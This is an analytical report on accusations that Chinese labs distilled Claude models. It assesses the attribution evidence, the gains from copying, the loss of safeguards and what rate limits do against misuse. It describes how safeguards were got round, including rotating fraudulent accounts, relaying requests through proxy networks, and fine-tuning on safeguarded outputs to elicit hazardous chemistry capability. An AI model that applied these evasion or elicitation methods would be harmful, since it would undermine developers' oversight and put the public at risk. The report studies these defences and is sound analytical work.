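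In each case, whatever the user had typed or uploaded went to an American company the user had not chosen to deal with. One person, whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese army, asked Kimi whether a man under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The surveillance data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed working login details for several firms. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database, and those relayed by Xiaomi contained the names and contact details of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

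Anthropic knows this because it examined the conversations. The proxy services that relayed them could presumably read them too, and any private details that the labs failed to remove may have ended up in training data. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to gather more conversations, since most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies often extend free trials to win customers, and the extension would have given Xiaomi more conversations to use whatever its motive.

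### What the attributions rest on

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. In February it described the evidence in general terms, listing IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

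The September report probably draws on more direct evidence. Several labs had Claude write parts of their training systems, so Anthropic could read the code and instructions. That would explain how Anthropic can name the versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that were trained on the harvested material.

This is good evidence if the description is accurate, but Anthropic has not published the logs for this case or its others. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these labs and argues that their copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

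Anthropic's identification of the labs is probably more reliable than its counts of their exchanges. One proxy network mixed copying with unrelated requests across more than 20,000 accounts, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic does not explain how it decides which exchanges belong to whom. It also does not explain why it reported 25,000 Alibaba accounts in its June letter but a pool of nearly 5,000 in its September report. The second pool, whose size it does not give, may account for the difference.

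The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic in describing copying as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and in saying that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They infer the "critical core" claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot establish it, since a lab can collect a lot of material that contributes little to the finished model. Their entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that each company targeted, but not the number of exchanges.

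The advisory is only partly independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. But the agencies must have had other sources, since they name a company that Anthropic does not and cover copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Moonshot and Fable

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the best-known accusation. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said Moonshot had copied Claude Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. The three agencies repeated the claim in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data.

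Anthropic's own report doesn't mention this. It says only one copying case involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models, and it connects only Zhipu with Fable. The vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus models. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, perhaps from another route to the model, but neither the government nor Anthropic has explained the difference.

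Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to disable the model worldwide for a time. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days, minus the interruption, to collect Fable's answers. That is too short for those answers to have formed the basis of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but long enough to collect examples for a last round of fine-tuning, which is when developers usually add this kind of material.

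### Teachers that did not yet exist

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a clearer problem with dates. They say the company copied from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models", but most of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had released the original versions of both.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
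| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | Updated V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time for the original V3 and R1. Eight others came later. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product name.

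The agencies probably meant the whole R1 and V3 families, which DeepSeek kept updating through 2025. If so, DeepSeek could have trained some version on outputs from each model on the list, although Sonnet 4.5 is very unlikely to have contributed to any version before the final V3.2. The stated period is still wrong, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025.

These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek. A careless summary of real intelligence could easily contain them, and OpenAI originally suspected copying of its own models, two of which do pass the test. But the list is poor evidence about the R1 that made DeepSeek famous, and it suggests that nobody checked the advisory closely before publication. The agencies' list for Moonshot is odd too, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that a developer could copy from without deceiving OpenAI.

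### How the accused replied

The Chinese embassy called the White House's first accusation, in April, "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The fullest official answer is the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July after the accusation against Moonshot. The ministry said the American claims had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models trail American ones too closely to depend on copying, and that some already lead the world. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

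The argument about timing somewhat weakens the claim that Fable was essential to K3. It is much weaker as an argument against copying in general, because MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. The point about American companies does not account for permission. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use and adapt, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids using its outputs to build competing models.

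After the joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry said China's progress came from self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the foreign ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was publicly known to have rebutted them by 10 September. Alibaba had not immediately responded to the June accusation either.

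That silence is weak evidence, because a company facing possible sanctions may say nothing on its lawyers' advice. Still, the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly answered customers with Claude is specific and damaging, so an innocent company would have good reason to deny it. Outsiders could have tested the claim at the time by comparing the models' answers, as researchers have done with resellers.

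Critics in the United States raise a different objection. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors accusing it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. The comparison is fair because both cases involve taking material in bulk without the owner's permission. It weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, but has no bearing on whether the copying took place or on the customers whose private data the labs passed on.

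### Washington's response so far

The White House's first step was a memo of 23 April in which Kratsios promised to tell American AI companies about foreign copying campaigns and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that the State Department ordered its diplomats to raise the issue abroad the same month. Sharing information makes sense because the labs doing the copying move between developers and hide behind the same proxy networks, so when one company identifies a network, the others can use that information too.

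In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the material less valuable. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic had changed course in June after criticism of a similar practice, quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table", according to PC Watch (2026). The Entity List is a Commerce Department list that restricts American exports to those on it. By mid-October the department had not listed any company over copying, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Freifeld reports that the department had earlier held off listing DeepSeek on broader security grounds to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

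Adding a company to the Entity List would not necessarily stop it from copying models. Zhipu was already on the list when it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. A lab that uses false identities to get around one ban can ignore another, though a listing may make it harder to buy the chips it needs for training.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass one of them, H.R. 8283, arguing that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe. A bipartisan bill announced in October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering foreign copying, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

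Other proposals concern the finished models. Zhou describes a House bill, H.R. 10670, that would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Enforcing the Senate ban would require proving where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin. The report, dated 20 November, also recommends more sharing of threat information and measures to "impose costs on illicit extraction". It finds that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so rules aimed only at Chinese companies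 would miss these suppliers.

The strongest executive action is a Commerce Department rule on chips. It took effect on 19 November and requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing a gap in export controls. The rule does not forbid copying, but a lab still needs chips to train on the outputs it has collected.

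The developers' defences may already be having an effect. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A single anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against copying, but training a model of roughly three trillion parameters can run late for many other reasons.

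## How much a rival gains from copying

Counts of exchanges measure what a copier took from a model, but the copier's gain is the difference between the model it trained and the one it would have trained without those answers. Nobody has published that comparison for a frontier-sized model, so people infer the gain from how training works, from experiments on smaller models, and from how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The US agencies consider copying essential to the Chinese labs, while several people who train or study these models think the labs could manage without it.

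### Where the teacher's answers enter training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, largely from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is bad at following instructions and working through long problems. Post-training then turns it into a useful product, and rivals use most copied material at this stage.

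Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, describes the process in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A copier goes through roughly these steps:

1. Collect prompts. A dataset for supervised fine-tuning has typically had around a million, and good prompts are often the hardest part to get.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its responses, with the reasoning traces if possible. Lambert thinks responses without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.
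3. Filter the responses. Software can test whether code runs or whether a sum is right, and the copier discards the failures.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest. Some labs add this material earlier, towards the end of pretraining.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts.

In the fourth step, the student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its skills. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

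The teacher's text is much less useful in the fifth step. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, a checker gives the answer a reward r(x, y), and training raises the average reward

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the student itself would write y. The attempts have to come from the student, because it is learning which of its own habits succeed. Generating them takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects, and a copier cannot avoid that cost by collecting another model's answers.

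Copied answers can still help reinforcement learning start, because a student that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and makes 64 attempts at each one. It will find a correct answer to only 6% of the problems (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). If training on some of the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, it will find a correct answer to 96% of them.

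Researchers call such material "cold-start" data. It is most valuable in fields where the student model can solve almost none of the problems. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. The data adds much less where the student already solves a third of the problems.

A teacher can also help with the fifth step by grading the student's attempts, as Claude did for DeepSeek. Lambert doubts that this had much effect, because there were very few samples and model graders are unreliable. A model like Fable would also be too expensive to use for grading throughout reinforcement learning.

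### What small students learned

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reports that these models copied ChatGPT's style better than its ability. Human raters thought the models' answers were good, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the copied material did not cover.

Worked reasoning gives a student model more to learn from. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, on solutions to about 5,000 problems at a time. They tested it on school maths word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

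| Student's training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Solutions from a free model with seven billion parameters | About 57% | 15.2% |

On GSM8K, almost all of the gain came from the worked solutions. The student probably learned to write out its steps, which it needs to do when a problem takes several calculations. On MATH, the final answers alone produced most of the gain, and the commercial models' solutions added only about one to five percentage points. The student may be too small to learn the harder reasoning.

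In the last row, a free model taught the student about as well as the commercial ones did, which weakens the experiment as evidence of how much a rival gains from copying Claude or GPT. The free model may have had an advantage, because it shows its full reasoning while commercial APIs return summaries. But Lambert reports something similar from larger open projects, which have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often do best with a smaller, less obvious one.

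The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much frontier labs gain from copying. A student that starts below 1% has far more to gain than a model like Kimi K3, which can already do school maths. Allouah and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not show how much of the advantage would remain if every student then had extensive reinforcement learning. The labs in Anthropic's cases mostly wanted help with long programming tasks, which are very different from short maths problems.

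Larger student models retain much more of their teacher's ability than smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with four students trained on its answers. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
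| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute these students needed several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. The gap between the two tests is a reason not to generalise from either. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that copying can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method.

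A tenfold saving would matter because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a lab has a tenth of a rival's compute and copying makes it three times as efficient, it performs as if it had 30% of the rival's compute, a large gain that still leaves it well behind.

### How far 16 million exchanges could go

In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have produced roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens of training text in the first campaigns. The estimate is based on about 16.4 million exchanges between them, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion tokens. Lambert concluded that the copied material could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

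The result depends on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. It is also easy to count the same text many times, because each request in a long task usually repeats the conversation so far. If a session has 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 new tokens, the exchanges contain 210,000 tokens in total, an average of 10,500 each, but only 20,000 are new. If the February campaigns consisted of sessions like this, they produced about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset.

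But a copier may not need much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around four billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to nearly that many, 3.75 billion, at 25,000 tokens each, so their volume alone doesn't justify Lambert's dismissal of them as negligible for its next model. A better reason to think they mattered little is that DeepSeek used some of them for grading and for rewriting politically sensitive answers, neither of which teaches a student model to reason.

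The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September were nearly 12 times as large. At Lambert's lower rate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.9 trillion tokens, about 95 times Olmo 3's dataset. A lab with that much text is more likely to run short of varied, difficult prompts than of answers, so the extra volume probably added much less than the first few million exchanges did.

### The dispute over how much it matters

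Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. It also argues that the gains extend to other tasks, because a model uses general reasoning in nearly every task. These claims are plausible, but Anthropic has not said how large the uplift was, which student model it trained or what it compared that model with.

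The labs' behaviour is evidence that copying is worth something to them. Alibaba used the material for three successive versions of its Qwen model and moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. But labs may copy because it is cheap, so this behaviour doesn't show that copying is essential.

The US agencies go further and call copying the "critical core" of the labs' development. In Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes the more modest claim that copying is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. The public evidence supports his claim much better than the agencies'.

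Lambert thinks copying is becoming less important. Before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning accounted for more of a finished model's ability, so a good teacher model helped more. In February, Lambert wrote that copying was not "a crucial factor" in the Chinese labs' post-training. The much larger campaigns were not yet known, but the argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on the number of exchanges.

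Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and says that labs can do without a teacher model. DeepSeek's original R1 paper described a version that learned to reason from a base model through reinforcement learning alone, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd. A lab can also let its model make many attempts at each problem, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those.

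This independence requires more computing power. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 50 times as many attempts per correct answer as one that succeeds 5% of the time. The extra computation needed falls as the student improves. Millidge says the usual bottlenecks are other problems, such as finding varied tasks and building checkers that a model cannot fool, which a teacher's answers do not solve.

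DeepSeek's version without cold-start data is strong evidence that copying is not strictly necessary, but weaker evidence that R1 gained nothing from other models, because a base model's training text may already include their answers. Millidge raises this doubt about a recent Microsoft model. Its developers tried to keep reasoning traces out of its training text, but the internet is now full of them.

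Copying also replaces a product that American labs buy from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge thinks Chinese labs could hire experts too, but prefer to use models because models are cheaper and less trouble. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs this year, writes in Interconnected that China has no developed industry of this kind and that one team found local suppliers' work too poor to use. Xu still expects such an industry to appear if there is demand, so he thinks losing access to American models would be a "temporary setback" for some labs.

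Anthropic's more recent accusations have undermined one part of Xu's case, the argument that independent labs copy because they lack data, while labs inside large technology companies can use their parent's data and need copying much less. When Xu made this argument, Anthropic had accused only independent labs. It has since accused Alibaba of the largest copying campaign it has measured, and Xiaomi of another. Either these companies' own data was the wrong kind, or copying was attractive even to companies with plenty of data.

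Both sides have a stake in this question. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. Zyphra distils other companies' models, as Millidge acknowledges, and Lambert builds open models with the same methods. Lambert and Millidge give the more convincing account of how training works, but the gain is not necessarily small, because starting reinforcement learning a few months sooner is valuable when new frontier models appear every few months.

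### Whether Fable helped to train Kimi K3

The argument about timing is sharpest for Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to develop the model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

Lambert thinks Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 because of the timing. Lambert says developers use copied answers near the start of post-training, then do a lot of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot had at most 37 days, so it would have been hard to fit all of this in. A late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers probably wouldn't account for much of K3's ability.

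K3's test results do not settle the question. Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable, according to Gordon's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 is generally ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Most of the customer requests that Moonshot is known to have relayed went to Opus models. A student model can surpass its teacher, so K3's lead over Opus does not necessarily mean that it had a stronger teacher such as Fable. Xu believes a student can never surpass its teacher, but Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Reinforcement learning after distillation can also take a student past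 its teacher.

Kratsios and Lambert could both be partly right, because a developer can collect a model's answers without benefiting from them. Moonshot may have collected many of Fable's answers too late to use them for K3 but in time for its successor. Moonshot could also have trained on other models' answers. On 30 September OpenAI accused it of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

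Comparing K3's phrasing with Claude's might show that Moonshot copied a Claude model, but Fable and Opus may sound too alike to tell apart because they come from the same developer. Moonshot's dated training records would be much better evidence.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

If copying helped rivals a great deal, the copiers should stay close behind the leaders. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models is a rough test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

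On private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, open-weight models trail closed models by roughly eight to ten months. This estimate uses a different method from Epoch AI's, measuring the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The same method gives four to six months on public benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's figure, so the type of benchmark probably explains most of the difference.

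Developers can prepare for public tests, and some of the questions end up in training text. A copier may prepare for them unintentionally if the prompts it sends to the teacher resemble the tests. The private figure is therefore probably the better guide to real work. It may slightly overstate the gap, because testers often keep the questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly. Both figures probably predate Kimi K3, which may have narrowed the gap.

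The gap between American and Chinese labs was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had widened by 2026, even though the known copying campaigns became larger. This counts against the idea that copying determines how far behind the Chinese labs are. Copying may still have helped, because American labs were expanding their data centres over the same period and might have pulled further ahead if Chinese labs had not copied them.

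Neither figure isolates the effect of copying. The gap also depends on chips, talent, published research and when each company releases its models. If a leading company keeps its best model private, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Some open-weight models also come from OpenAI and Google, which nobody accuses of these campaigns. If the gap is eight months with copying, it could be nine months or 18 months without it.

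### An experiment that would isolate copying

A good experiment would start with a single base model close to frontier size and train four versions of it. All four would use the same prompts, the same amount of computing power and the same reinforcement learning. Only the cold-start material would differ:

- answers from a closed frontier model
- answers from the best open-weight model
- the student's own correct attempts
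- solutions by paid experts

Comparing the third version with the first would show what a teacher adds, and comparing it with the second would show what a closed model adds beyond one that anybody can download. The tests should be private and cover long tasks. Each version would need several training runs, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

The most useful result would be how much training time copying saves. For example, copying would save three weeks if the version that learned from its own attempts needed that much more training to match the version that learned from Claude. Repeating the experiment with student models of different sizes would show whether the benefit shrinks as their ability approaches Claude's.

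Such an experiment would be expensive, and an outside laboratory would need permission from the teacher model's owner. Anthropic is in a good position to run one because it has already studied distillation from its own models. It could start by publishing those results.

A sudden loss of access would provide weaker evidence, but without the expense. Xu predicts that independent labs would suffer most and then recover. Researchers could compare their progress before and after the loss with that of labs that had copied less, although other events, such as new chip restrictions, could affect the two groups differently.

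### Commercial and strategic losses

The commercial loss is the revenue a developer misses out on because a copy competes with its model. Kratsios said in his April memo that copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International quotes the memo's narrower point that the copies seem comparable "on select benchmarks". That can be enough to win customers who only need a model for simple tasks.

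Some customers who leave for a Chinese model would have left even if its developer had not copied Claude. The model may be cheap because its developer accepts lower profits or publishes the parameters for free, and it might have been good enough without Claude's answers. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $200 million a month until a rival catches up. If copying lets the rival catch up after six months instead of eight, the loss from copying is $400 million, though the rival's whole business may be worth far more.

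Governments are concerned about the strategic loss. In February, Anthropic warned that foreign labs could put copied capabilities into "military, intelligence, and surveillance systems", according to Fox News. Copying may also weaken American controls on chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because the owner of the teacher model has already paid to develop the ability and runs the model on its own chips. Opening accounts is also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

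How serious copying is depends on whether the aim is to stay ahead of a rival or to keep it from reaching a certain level at all. Copying mainly helps a lab catch up, and Epoch AI thinks the lab would have to innovate faster itself to overtake the leaders. Xu suggests that allowing some copying might help keep a competitor behind, arguing that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. This policy would be risky because students sometimes do surpass their teachers, and a lab that catches up cheaply can spend the savings on its own research.

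Commercial and strategic losses can occur separately. A copy that is good at customer service could take a lot of business from Anthropic without helping any army. A state that used a copied model only for intelligence work would gain a strategic advantage without taking customers from anyone.

### The loss of safeguards

Training on a model's answers does not copy the safeguards around it. The classifiers that screen requests to Claude are separate systems on Anthropic's servers, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers does not get them. The rival's model could learn some of Claude's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the training data included refusals, and the rival has good reason to filter those out.

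Kratsios's memo says that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models. This is misleading, because a copier starts without Claude's classifiers and then decides whether to build its own. Models can also lack safeguards without being copies, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections, whether or not its developer used Claude. Copying therefore adds to the danger mainly by making such models more capable, or capable sooner.

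Anthropic also says its research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". If so, a developer who copies a model only to get a better programming assistant could accidentally produce a more dangerous model, and filters that block dangerous subjects would do little to prevent it.

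Some published evidence supports this. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one hazardous area of chemistry, training an open model on a protected frontier model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. But several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the evidence is not independent. They were also trying to produce a dangerous ability, while a company copying Claude's programming skills would not be, so the effect of ordinary copying could be much smaller.

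The claim is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills as writing and debugging software, and most of the labs set out to copy those skills. Biology depends more on specialised knowledge that programming sessions do not contain, and on laboratory work that no model can do for a novice.

Anthropic has not published the size of the effect or said what baseline it used. If the baseline was a student trained without a teacher, the result overstates the harm that Anthropic could prevent by stopping copiers, because the student might have gained much of the same ability from a good open-weight teacher.

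## What rate limits do against each kind of misuse

A rate limit applies to each account separately, so how much it hinders an abuser depends on how many accounts their project needs and what each one costs. The project might be a grant application, a break-in, a month of scam conversations or a training set.

### The price of more accounts

Suppose a project needs Q exchanges within T days, and each account may make c exchanges a day. The abuser needs

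n = Q / (cT)

accounts, rounded up. If an account costs a dollars, the limit costs the abuser n × a.

Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. The index covers more than 500 platforms of all kinds, but an API account also needs a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. For a stricter check, Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) reports that iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes, sold for under $30 on the black market. A range of $0.26 to $30 per account is therefore a reasonable guess, though nobody has published a price for AI accounts.

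A project of 10 million exchanges in 50 days needs 200 accounts if each account is allowed 1,000 exchanges a day. At the high price, those accounts cost $6,000. If the developer halves the allowance, the project needs 400 accounts and costs $6,000 more. If each exchange costs two cents, the abuser is already paying $200,000 for the exchanges, so the extra accounts add 3% to the bill. The lower allowance also halves how much every honest customer can do each day.

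If a misuse project is small enough for one account's allowance to cover it, tightening the rate limit has no effect until the allowance falls below what the project needs.

### Biology fits inside ordinary use

The reseller's customer who had Claude draft an orthopoxvirus grant application needed about an hour. A 10,000-word application would contain roughly 13,000 tokens. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2, so one draft would use about eight seconds' worth of the allowance, and twenty would use less than three minutes' worth. Any cap low enough to stop this project would also stop a student who wants help with a dissertation.

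Longer projects are no easier to catch with rate limits. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If that meant 5,000 messages in 30 days, the average was about 167 a day. A cap of 100 a day would have extended the work to 50 days or required a second account.

A different kind of limit, which counts only the requests a classifier blocks, could help here. Suppose the classifier misses one dangerous request in 10,000, and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker who kept trying would go through about 500 accounts for each success. Most customers would never come near such a limit, but biologists whose lawful work often sets off the classifier would be the first to lose their accounts.

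### Long attacks and stolen keys

Hacking agents use far more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 79,000 a minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. Most of an agent's tokens are input, because it rereads its earlier work at every step, so a run of this size would probably fit within those limits. At $168 a run, the tier's $500 monthly spending cap would allow two such runs a month.

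Delay helps more against hacking than against other misuse, because a security team may catch an intruder over five days that it would have missed over 15 hours. A developer would have to cap usage at about 10,000 tokens a minute to stretch the median run to five days. That cap would also slow honest programmers' agents working at a similar pace, and an attacker could regain some of the lost speed by using more accounts.

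A thief with a stolen key doesn't need to buy accounts. On Anthropic's Scale tier, the owner's limit is $200,000 of usage a month, as much as 400 accounts on the lowest tier and enough for more than 1,000 runs like the one above. A spending limit close to the owner's normal usage would make a stolen key less valuable, but it could cut off the owner's own software in a busy week.

### Scams send few messages to each person

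The studio behind the fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Those people received at most about 94 messages each on average, or fewer than seven a day, so to them it looked like a slow conversation.

The total was not large by API standards either. It averaged about 117 messages a minute, and the lowest tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. Under that limit alone, a single account could have sent about 34 times as much traffic, although its spending cap would have stopped it much sooner.

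A much stricter cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have forced the studio to use nearly 1,700 accounts. The accounts would have cost between about $440 and $51,000, or two cents to two dollars for each person the studio talked to. Only a scam that earns very little per target would become unprofitable. The cap would restrict an honest companion app just as much, because it sends the same kind of traffic.

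Casual abuse is different because each person needs only one account and may act on impulse, so the price of the first account is what matters. When X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users, the number of images fell significantly, even though anyone willing to pay could continue.

### Copying, divided by the number of accounts

Copying requires by far the most exchanges, so one would expect rate limits to work best against it. Anthropic puts Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The table shows this and other reported totals divided by the number of accounts. The figures in the second row come from Anthropic's June letter to two senators.

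| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 | Over 3,500 | At most about 860 |
| Alibaba, April to June | Over 28.8 million | 45 | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu | Over 3 million | 10 | 273 | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | At most about 6 |

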